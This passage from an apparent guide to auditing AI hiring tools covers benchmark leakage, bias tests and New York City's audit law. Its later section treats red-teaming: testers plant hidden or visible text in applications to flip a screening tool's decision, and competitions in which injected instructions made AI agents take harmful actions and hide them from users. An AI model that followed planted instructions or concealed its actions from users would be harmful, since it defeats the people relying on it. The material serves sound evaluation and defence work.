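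Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between benchmarks does not prove that they are badly made, because a concept such as bias may have several distinct parts. Still, an auditor can't treat a high score on one "bias" benchmark as evidence about bias in general, let alone bias in hiring. The auditor should read a sample of the questions and ask what else could produce a right or wrong answer.

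### Leaked test questions

Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the web, which can include published test questions with their answers. A model that has seen them may repeat an answer it could not have worked out. Bean and colleagues think this is likely to happen even when developers act in good faith.

The reviewers' main example is GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems. Models scored significantly lower on a new set of similar questions, which the reviewers regard as a likely sign of leakage. The comparison is not conclusive, because new questions can also be harder than the old ones. The reviewers recommend keeping some questions unpublished and adding a "canary string", a unique piece of text that makes it easier to find the benchmark in training data.

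Testers increasingly keep their questions or answers private. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests language models, revised its overall index in October so that 60% of it uses private questions or unpublished answers. NIST has launched a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen.

Job applications are private, so the logistics company's test set is less likely to have leaked to the model's supplier. The company's programmers can still spoil the test set if they keep adjusting the prompt and rerunning the same 1,500 applications until the score rises, because this partly fits the prompt to those applications. Bean and colleagues describe a similar effect for popular benchmarks, as developers come to favour techniques that suit the test. The company should set aside several hundred applications that its programmers never see, and use them only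 for the final check. Even with a secret test set, a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and a sound score can still differ from results with real users.

### Overall rank and wrong guesses

A company choosing a model for its screening tool might start with an overall ranking. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in November, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It also reported that Astra, at its highest effort setting, had a "hallucination rate" of 59%. The figure comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which a model may decline to answer:

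hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

Astra therefore guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The hallucination rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4% in October, according to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. Yet Argon scored only 50 on the overall index, behind at least five other models. Its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, ranked first with a score of 59, but its hallucination rate was higher, at 11%.

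A model can rank so high while guessing so often because the index gives little weight to avoiding wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine evaluations, including AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions. Accuracy on those questions counts for 10% of the index and avoiding wrong guesses for 5%. The 55-point gap between Astra and Argon in avoiding wrong guesses is therefore worth only 2.75 points of the overall score, which a model can easily make up elsewhere in the index.

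To illustrate such a gap with hypothetical numbers, suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, giving about 24 wrong answers. Another answers only 45 correctly but guesses on 4% of the rest, giving about two wrong answers. The first model gives more correct answers, but the second may be the better choice for a task in which a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

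A model's overall score can also rise while it gets worse at the task a particular user needs. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, scored two points higher on the index than its predecessor but 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about code, because it left out key facts more often. If the screening tool's supplier switches to a newer model, the logistics company should rerun its own tests, however well the new model ranks.

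Neither model's hallucination rate predicts how it would treat job applications, since recalling facts is a different task from judging a CV. But the rate does suggest testing whether the screening tool guesses when it lacks information. The tool can mark an application only "interview" or "decline", so it has to guess when a page is missing or illegible. The company could add a third mark, "cannot judge", that sends the application to a recruiter. The tester could then remove the work history from 200 applications and count how many the tool still marks "interview" or "decline".

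## Bias tests that compare groups of people

A low overall error rate can hide a much higher one among women, older people or an ethnic minority. Testers look for such differences in two ways. In a group comparison, they use decisions about real applicants, usually from the tool's log, to compare how the groups fared. In a paired test, they send the tool two applications that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as the applicant's name, and compare the two scores.

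### What each design can detect

Suppose someone at the logistics company rewrites the prompt to favour unbroken recent experience. If more women than men among the applicants have taken time off to raise children, a group comparison will probably show a lower interview rate for women. A paired test may show no difference, because both applications in a pair have the same work history.

However, a group comparison doesn't show what caused the gap. The women may have applied for more competitive vacancies, or fewer of them may have held the right driving licence. In a paired test, only the sign of group membership differs, so that sign must be the cause of any consistent gap.

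The sign of group membership also has to reach the model. The screening tool removes names, so two applications that differ only in the name become identical, and the test checks little more than whether the names were removed. A more useful pair mentions captaining a women's football team in one copy and a men's team in the other. In an invented test of 1,000 such pairs, the marks agree in 970. In 22 of the other 30 pairs, only the men's captain gets an interview, and in 8 only the women's captain does. The gap in interview rates is 14 in 1,000, or 1.4 percentage points.

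McNemar's test, a standard check on whether chance could explain such a gap, ignores the pairs that agree. With *b* and *c* as the numbers of disagreements in each direction, it gives

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (14 − 1)² / 30 ≈ 5.6

If disagreements were equally likely in both directions, a value above 3.84 would occur at most about 5% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 1.4 points also understate how often the marks changed, because eight disagreements in each direction cancel out. Some of the 30 disagreements may come from the model's ordinary variation between runs.

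### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Group comparisons usually start from the selection rate, here the share of a group that the tool marks "interview". The impact ratio compares two of these rates:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

In an invented sample, the screening tool marks 300 of 1,000 men and 228 of 950 women "interview". The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.80.

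That is exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages one group whether or not anyone intended it. Under the rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a reason to investigate. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software, stresses that the rule is a convention, not a law, though employers and developers have good reason to aim for it. Its federal backing is also in dispute. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports a federal memo from June arguing that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main US statute on job discrimination.

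If the screening tool had marked one fewer woman "interview", its ratio would have fallen to 0.796. The 95% interval, calculated on a logarithmic scale as is usual for a ratio, runs from about 0.69 to 0.93, so an auditor cannot tell from this sample whether the tool meets the threshold. But the whole interval lies below 1, which is good evidence that the tool selects women less often than men. An auditor should report both findings, because a company could truthfully announce a ratio of 0.80 and leave out the evidence that the tool selects women less often.

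More data would narrow the interval, but even if the observed ratio were 0.85, the company would need about 11,000 applications to bring the lower end above 0.80.

The ratio also depends on how selective the tool is. A six-point gap gives a ratio of 0.93 when the selection rates are 90% and 84%, 0.80 when they are 30% and 24%, and 0.40 when they are 10% and 4%. Both the ratio and the percentage-point gap are hard to interpret without the selection rates.

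### Equal error rates

The impact ratio takes no account of which applicants deserved an interview. If recruiters would have interviewed exactly 30% of the men and 24% of the women, a tool that agreed with them every time would still have a ratio of 0.80. A tester who has the recruiters' judgements can compare error rates instead. With "strong" meaning that the recruiters would have interviewed the applicant, and "weak" that they would not, the two error rates are

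false negative rate = strong applicants declined / all strong applicants

false positive rate = weak applicants marked "interview" / all weak applicants

A tool has equal error rates if its false positive rate and its false negative rate are each the same for every group. In the functional test, the tool wrongly declined 30 of 300 strong applicants. Suppose half of the 300 were women, and the tool declined 20 strong women and 10 strong men. Its false negative rate is then 13.3% for women and 6.7% for men. The rate for women is twice as high, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from just below zero to 13.4 percentage points, so the true rates could be equal. A test large enough to estimate an overall error rate can be too small to compare groups.

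### Why the measures conflict

Suppose recruiters consider 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women strong, and the tool has equal error rates:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants marked "interview" | 36 of 40 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Weak applicants marked "interview" | 6 of 60 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All applicants marked "interview" | 42 of 100 | 26 of 100 |
| Share of those marked "interview" who are strong | 36 of 42 (86%) | 18 of 26 (69%) |

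The impact ratio is 26/42, or 0.62, far below four-fifths. To select women at the same rate as men, the tool would have to mark 42 women "interview". Only 20 women are strong, so at least 22 of those selected would be weak, and the false positive rate for women would rise from 10% to at least 27.5%.

Precision, in the last row of the table, also differs. A recruiter who reads the applications marked "interview" will find more weak candidates among the women, and may trust the tool's judgement of women less. To raise women's precision to 86% while keeping the same 18 strong women, the tool would have to let through only 3 weak women. Their false positive rate would then be under 4%, compared with 10% for men.

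Better programming can't remove this conflict. If *s* is the share of a group who are strong (its "base rate"), *v* the precision and *r* the share of strong applicants whom the tool finds, then

false positive rate = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *r*

If two groups have the same *v* and *r* but different *s*, their false positive rates must differ unless the tool selects no weak applicants or no strong ones. Even a perfect tool would select applicants from the two groups at different rates.

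The company must therefore name a measure in its claim and defend the choice. "The tool declines strong women at most three percentage points more often than strong men" is testable, but it relies on the recruiters' judgement of who is strong. If they underrate women, a tool that copies their judgements will appear to have equal error rates. The impact ratio does not rely on those judgements, so it is more useful when the auditor distrusts the recruiters. However, it cannot distinguish an unfair tool from a real difference between the applicants.

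### Language models in place of recruiters

Economists developed paired tests to study human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with names common among White Americans received about 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans. Callbacks were rare, so the gap was only 3.2 percentage points, but the impact ratio was about 0.67. A later experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

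Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the design with 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender but different names. Each model played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to offering the candidate a phone interview. To test for gender bias, the researchers compared 48,048 pairs on 13 of the models.

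The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 points. None of the others significantly favoured White names, and most favoured Black names. Results for six of the models show the range:

| Model | Race gap in points (plus favours White names) | Gender gap in points (plus favours men) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not clearly different from zero | −5.80 |
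| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, perhaps due to changes in the training that follows a model's initial training on text. That may be right, but the older generation in their study consists of a single model. There is stronger evidence that a bias result for one model can't be assumed to hold for another. If the screening tool's supplier switches models, both the size and direction of the bias may change.

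The largest race gap, 3.01 points in favour of Black names, came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Its answers differed in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, and most of those differences cancelled out. Some may have nothing to do with race, since a model that is sensitive to small changes in wording might also change its answer between two White names. Testing pairs of names from the same group would help to separate the two effects.

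These models saw little more about each job than the employer, title and location. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested prompts more like those a company would use. They began with simple tests from earlier research, including one with real IT résumés, and changed the names to signal race and gender. Every prompt also included one of four versions of an instruction not to discriminate. Under these conditions, the race gaps were close to zero.

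The researchers then added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". Asking for reasons before the answer removed those gaps, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. Across the experiments, differences in interview rates reached 12 points when averaged over the four wordings and 15 points for particular combinations. The bias always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

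The bias remained about as large when Karvonen and Marks deleted a possible cause, the language about diversity in Meta's description. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its built-in reasoning, changed its decision when the race or gender signal changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. An auditor who reads only a tool's stated reasons could therefore miss a bias that a paired test would expose.

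Another of their experiments is directly relevant to the name remover because it used résumés without names. The researchers added membership of a college's alumni network. Some versions listed Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and others listed Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. Models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college can also signal prestige or location, so this result alone does not prove that the models inferred race.

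For better evidence, the researchers edited the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. Using a separate set of texts, they found the average difference between activations for Black and White candidates, and treated it as a direction *u*. They then moved each activation *v* to the midpoint *b* along that direction:

*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*

Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the position of *v* along *u*. Editing race and gender in this way shrank the college gap, which suggests that race was at least part of the cause. The edits kept the measured bias below 2.5 points in every setting tested, but lowered scores on a general knowledge benchmark by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The logistics company could not make these edits itself because it rents its model and has no access to the activations.

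Most of the study's prompts had no detailed job description, and its tests compared only Black candidates with White candidates and men with women. Even so, its results give the auditor a strong reason to run paired tests through the whole screening tool, with the company's own prompt, real job descriptions and usual selectivity. Finding no bias with a simpler prompt is only weak evidence that the tool is unbiased in use.

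### New York City's compulsory bias audit

New York City was the first place to make bias audits of commercial hiring software compulsory. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor, which must include a test for disparate impact. Enforcement began in July 2023. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the minimum calculations:

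- the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group
- the same figures for combinations, such as Hispanic women
- the number of people the tool assessed whose sex, race or ethnicity is unknown

If a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can miss a serious disparity among the top scorers. If half of the men and half of the women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.00, even if the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants and they are all men.

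The auditor must use records of the tool's real use unless there are too few, in which case test data is allowed. The employer must publish the results before using the tool, and an audit is valid for one year. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, adds that auditors may not guess applicants' race or sex from other data, but it sets no standard for statistical significance. The law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

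The rule's worked example shows how imprecise an impact ratio can be for a small group. A tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for an impact ratio of 0.789 against White men, the only ratio in the example below 0.80. One more selection would raise it to 0.90, and the 95% interval around 0.789 runs from about 0.44 to 1.40. Because these women make up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may leave out their ratio, but must give a reason and still publish how many there were and their selection rate.

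Employers that share a tool may pool their data, even if they hire for different kinds of job. Suppose the tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women at a large employer, and 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women at a small one. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.50 at the small employer, but it could publish the pooled ratio of 0.95.

*Null Compliance* reports that 155 student investigators searched for audits and notices from 391 employers about five months after enforcement began, and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the software. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgement or outweigh every other factor in it. The law would cover the screening tool if the jobs were in New York, because nobody reads the applications it declines. If recruiters read every application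 and gave the tool's mark no more weight than their own view, the same software could fall outside the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports 116 public audits found by early November 2024 and describes extensive difficulties in locating them.

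The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, then examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department received two complaints in the period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), but that low number is little reassurance when so many test calls failed.

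The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, a larger budget and staff, and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In May a council member proposed an office within the department to handle complaints about AI, and Hoodline reported that the bill had gone to committee.

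### False comfort or a number to contest

Critics objected that the audit was too narrow before it began. In the department's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, one commenter argued that bias is too complex for a simple ratio, and that auditors must also consider whether a tool's scores are valid. For an extreme example, suppose 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are strong candidates. A tool selects exactly the 30 strong men, then picks 30 women by lottery. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00, but the tool will reject about 21 of the 30 strong women. The required figures also leave out age and disability, so a tool that rejected everyone over 50 could pass.

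The law can be defended because it gives outsiders information to check, most of which would otherwise stay private. Because the companies had posted their audits, the Comptroller's staff could find problems the department had missed. Employers must also publish the number of applicants in each group, so a reader can calculate a confidence interval that the audit leaves out.

This defence is convincing for researchers and regulators, but less so for applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits. An applicant who does find a bad ratio cannot sue under this law, which sets no minimum ratio for employers to meet.

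The defence also works only for audits that employers publish. *Null Compliance* found that nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.80, and suggests that employers' discretion may be one reason. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. An employer with a poor ratio may therefore save money by not publishing its audit, so the posted ratios cannot show how hiring tools in the city treat applicants overall.

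## Red-team tests that search for failures

Some applicants will try to fool the screening tool to get an interview. A red team plays the part of these attackers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a Prussian war game of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy.

### From the plan to the retest

In this invented example, the logistics company hires four testers for ten days. They must find out whether text placed in an application can change the tool's mark from "decline" to "interview". Before they start, they agree on the terms with the company:

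| Decision | Terms of the exercise |
|---|---|
| Harm in view | A weak applicant gets an interview by manipulating the tool |
| Assumed attacker | An applicant with ordinary computer skills and no help from inside the company |
| Access | The testers submit applications to a copy of the tool and see each mark at once, but cannot see the prompt or the code |
| Effort | Four people for ten working days |
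| Success | The added text changes the mark in at least 8 of 10 repeat submissions |
| Judge | A program compares the marks, and a recruiter confirms that the added text describes no real qualification |
| After a finding | The company repairs the tool, and a different team searches again |

The functional test showed that some marks change even between identical files, so a red team that tries hundreds of altered applications will see a few marks change by chance. The success rule therefore requires repeat submissions.

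The terms on access are harder to get right. The testers have an easier task than a real applicant, who learns only one result, perhaps weeks later. But the company rents its language model from a supplier, and an applicant could rent the same model and practise on it.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the makeup of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the system's access to tools can significantly change what a red team finds. An auditor should therefore ask for these details along with the findings. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions an auditor can use. They cover the version of the system, the team's likely blind spots, whether its resources match those of a real attacker, and who must fix the problems it finds.

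The four testers find two ways to change the mark. One uses text that a human reader would not notice, and the other uses text in plain view. The company repairs both weaknesses and then runs three checks:

- It repeats the two known attacks 300 times on different applications, and neither works.
- Four new testers search for other attacks for ten days, with the same access, and find none.
- The original tester reruns the functional test, because code that strips out suspicious text might also strip out an honest applicant's work history.

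### What a failure proves and what finding none proves

The first team disproved the claim that text in an application can never change the mark, for which one reproducible success was enough.

A single failure disproves a claim that a system never fails, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the system fails. Suppose a tester runs 520 prompts to decide whether a system's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, and sees one failure. By Kaur's formula, that result is about seven times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%, because a rate of 1% would usually produce about five failures.

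The second team's result supports only a statement about that team's search. The company may claim that:

- two attacks worked on the old version and failed in 300 trials on the repaired one, so each probably now succeeds less than about 2% of the time
- four further testers, with the stated access and ten days, found no other attack

The 2% comes from the rule of 3 / *n*, with *n* = 150 trials of each attack, and assumes the trials are roughly independent. The company cannot claim that applicants are unable to manipulate the tool, because a fifth tester or an eleventh day of testing might have produced another attack.

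Random testing allows a stronger conclusion than human red-teaming. *STADS* (2018) presents a statistical framework for testing software with randomly generated inputs. Even if no input exposes an error, the framework gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input will. Human testers don't choose attacks at random, so their failed attempts don't provide that limit.

How much a search that finds nothing should reassure an auditor depends on how well the red team distinguishes weak systems from strong ones. Suppose a team would break 90% of systems with a serious weakness and 10% of acceptably strong systems. Finding nothing is then nine times as likely with a strong system (90% against 10%), which is good evidence of strength. If the team would also break 85% of strong systems, finding nothing is only 1.5 times as likely with a strong system (15% against 10%). Kaur uses similar figures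 to argue that a high success rate does not by itself make a red team's results informative.

Nobody knows these percentages for a real team, but the auditor can estimate them roughly. Before the second search, the company could give the new testers the unrepaired tool without telling them about the two weaknesses. If they find both within a few days, a later failure to find weaknesses in the repaired tool is stronger evidence. If they find neither, it is very weak evidence. As with mutation testing, this check shows only whether the testers can find weaknesses like the ones left in the tool.

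### Attack success rates and failures in use

Red teams often summarise their work in one figure:

attack success rate = successful attempts / all attempts

The failure rate in real use also depends on how many people attack the system and how skilled they are. In a hypothetical year, 1 in 500 of the company's 20,000 applicants tries to manipulate the tool, and 30% of them succeed. That makes 12 successes, or 0.06% of applications. If someone posts a working trick online, the number of successes could rise a hundredfold in a month without any change to the tool.

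In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested deliberately difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. They checked whether the results predicted which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common in use with a new model. Among kinds whose real rate changed by at least half, the prompts predicted the right direction 54% of the time, little better than chance.

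The researchers also took a representative sample of recent conversations and had the new model write the next reply. For the same kinds of misbehaviour, this method correctly predicted whether rates would rise or fall 92% of the time. The predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. In the worst prediction for GPT-5.4, the predicted rate of one kind of cheating was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. For that model, assuming that every rate would stay the same did about as well overall, because many rates barely changed.

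### When two attack success rates can be compared

A company choosing between two models may want to pick the one with the lower attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for such a comparison in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The two rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately. In practice, this means checking the number of tries, the attackers' goals and the judge.

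**Tries.** Many studies count a goal as achieved if any one of several tries works. With a chance *p* of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If a single try succeeds 1% of the time, at least one of 392 tries will succeed about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a study by Huang and colleagues gave a new attack method 392 replies per goal to choose from and an older method only one. The study reported success rates of 89% for the new method and 31% for the older one, but this comparison could not show which method was better.

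Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition alone. They gave a small Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful requests, without any special attack, and sampled 50 replies to each. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on that model, though with a slightly different judge.

**Goals.** Some of those 160 requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, the researchers judged that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answers the acceptable requests will score worse than one that refuses them, but it is not less safe.

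**Judge.** Even an equally accurate judge can make two equally safe systems look different. If *α* is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = *α* × (share of real successes the judge counts) + (1 − *α*) × (share of failed attacks the judge wrongly counts)

A judge that decides whether attacks succeeded can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look more vulnerable. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge correctly classifies about 80% of the replies from each. On the first system, it counts 90% of real successes and 30% of failed attacks as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it counts 76% of real successes and 16% of failed attacks as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. They recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system.

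Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured the effect with real judges. They gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models under attack. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two judges disagreed about which model was weaker:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A human researcher | 4.2% | 5.0% |
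| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 14 Llama 3 replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 32 refusals by Llama 3, mostly because the requests were about bombs or other weapons. One person made the human judgements, so they are a point of reference, not the truth. The gap between models under the HarmBench classifier could be due to chance once the analysis corrects for the number of comparisons.

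Researchers often leave these choices unstated. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. They recommend stating the definition, checking the judge against a small human-labelled sample, and testing whether a comparison holds under more than one judge.

Judging is easier with the screening tool because a program can check whether the mark changed. If the tool also wrote reasons for its decisions, the company would have to define what makes a reason harmful before it could count the harmful ones.

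### Competitions and public exercises

Public competitions bring in far more attackers than a company can hire. The company Gray Swan AI ran two large ones in which people attacked AI agents in simulated workplaces. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, which ran for a month in the spring of 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, in which attackers planted instructions in material that an agent reads, a danger the screening tool also faces.

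| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |

Every model failed in both competitions. In the first, attacks through planted text succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. An auditor who tests only what users type would miss the more successful kind of attack.

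In the second competition, an attack had to trigger a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, hide it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since released newer models, so this ranking is out of date.

The competition also shows how much a success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of the 67,634 attempts that participants submitted for judging. Participants could look at the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attempt.

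Dziemian and colleagues caution that their results do not show how often real attacks succeed. Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers would rarely have this information. But each attack had only one turn, so the results may understate the danger from attackers who can adapt over a longer exchange. Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady rate until the competition ended, which suggests that participants had not run out of ways to attack.

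Other public exercises aim for a wider range of testers. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe three from late 2024:

- In an online exercise for NIST's ARIA pilot, any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make mistakes and a film guide reveal spoilers.
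- At a security conference, testers drawn from the 30 best performers in that exercise attacked office software from four companies. They also assessed whether NIST's list of AI risks was a useful guide for red-teaming.
- An exercise led by Singapore's media regulator looked for bias in nine countries and languages.

Kennedy and colleagues argue that company testers are often too alike to find the full range of harms, and that the public can help. This is plausible, since a tester from one country may not recognise an insult from another. But their short paper does not compare the failures each group found, so it does not show how much public testers added.

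A large crowd of testers can also miss some harms. Feffer and colleagues found that crowds with limited time tended to concentrate on harms that were easy to produce, and could leave harder ones untested. Prizes based on how many failures a tester finds may make this worse.

### Forecasting rare failures

A system with a billion users can fail every day in ways that no test of a few thousand prompts would reveal. Running more prompts soon becomes impractical, so several research groups have tried to forecast rare failures from smaller samples.

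Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model's replies vary. A prompt that the model refuses today may still have a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a harmful reply. The researchers estimate this chance for each prompt in a sample, take the ten highest values and extend their trend to a larger number of prompts. If *p*(*n*) is the highest chance to expect among *n* prompts, the trend is

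−ln *p*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* come from the sample. In other words, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln *p* by the same fraction. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance. The value of −ln *p* has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. Two more falls of a third bring it to about 2.05, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should have a chance of about 13%.

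The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem, but with an error of that size, the actual risk behind a forecast of 1% could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The method also assumes that future prompts resemble the sample, which stops being true when attackers learn from their failures.

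Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast what happens when an attacker keeps trying. Their formula estimates the share of goals that an attacker will still not have achieved after *N* tries, from the share after a smaller number *n*:

share unachieved after *N* = share unachieved after *n* × (*n* / *N*)^*α*

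The value of *α* depends on how much the attacker's chance of success varies from goal to goal. If *α* is 0.4 and the attacker has failed on 60% of goals after 100 tries at each, the forecast is that it will still have failed on about 24% after 1,000 tries. The researchers used 100 tries per goal to predict success rates at 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

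They also found that one attack method did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A useful comparison should therefore give both methods the same number of tries, and that number should be realistic for the attacker in question.

For still rarer failures, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter a copy of the model so that it fails more often, then correct for the change. Each failing reply *y* from the altered copy counts as

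probability of *y* under the original model / probability of *y* under the altered copy

For example, if the original gives a certain failing reply once in 10 million runs and the altered copy gives it once in 100, each appearance in the copy's runs counts as 0.00001 of a failure. The average over all those runs, counting runs without a failure as zero, estimates the original's failure rate for that prompt.

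The researchers tested this on events as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events on GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true rate, using only 128 replies per estimate after the copy had been trained. Leading models are far larger than the ones in the study. GPT-2 Small has about 120 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the larger model has 2.6 billion. The logistics company could not use the method anyway, because it cannot alter its supplier's model.

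Such estimates can also be falsely reassuring. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows that some methods return exactly zero when their search misses every failing input, while others tend to estimate too high. In its experiments on small models, the best method depended on whether underestimates or false alarms were considered worse. An auditor who sees an estimate of zero should check whether the method found any failures.

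### The charge of "security theater"

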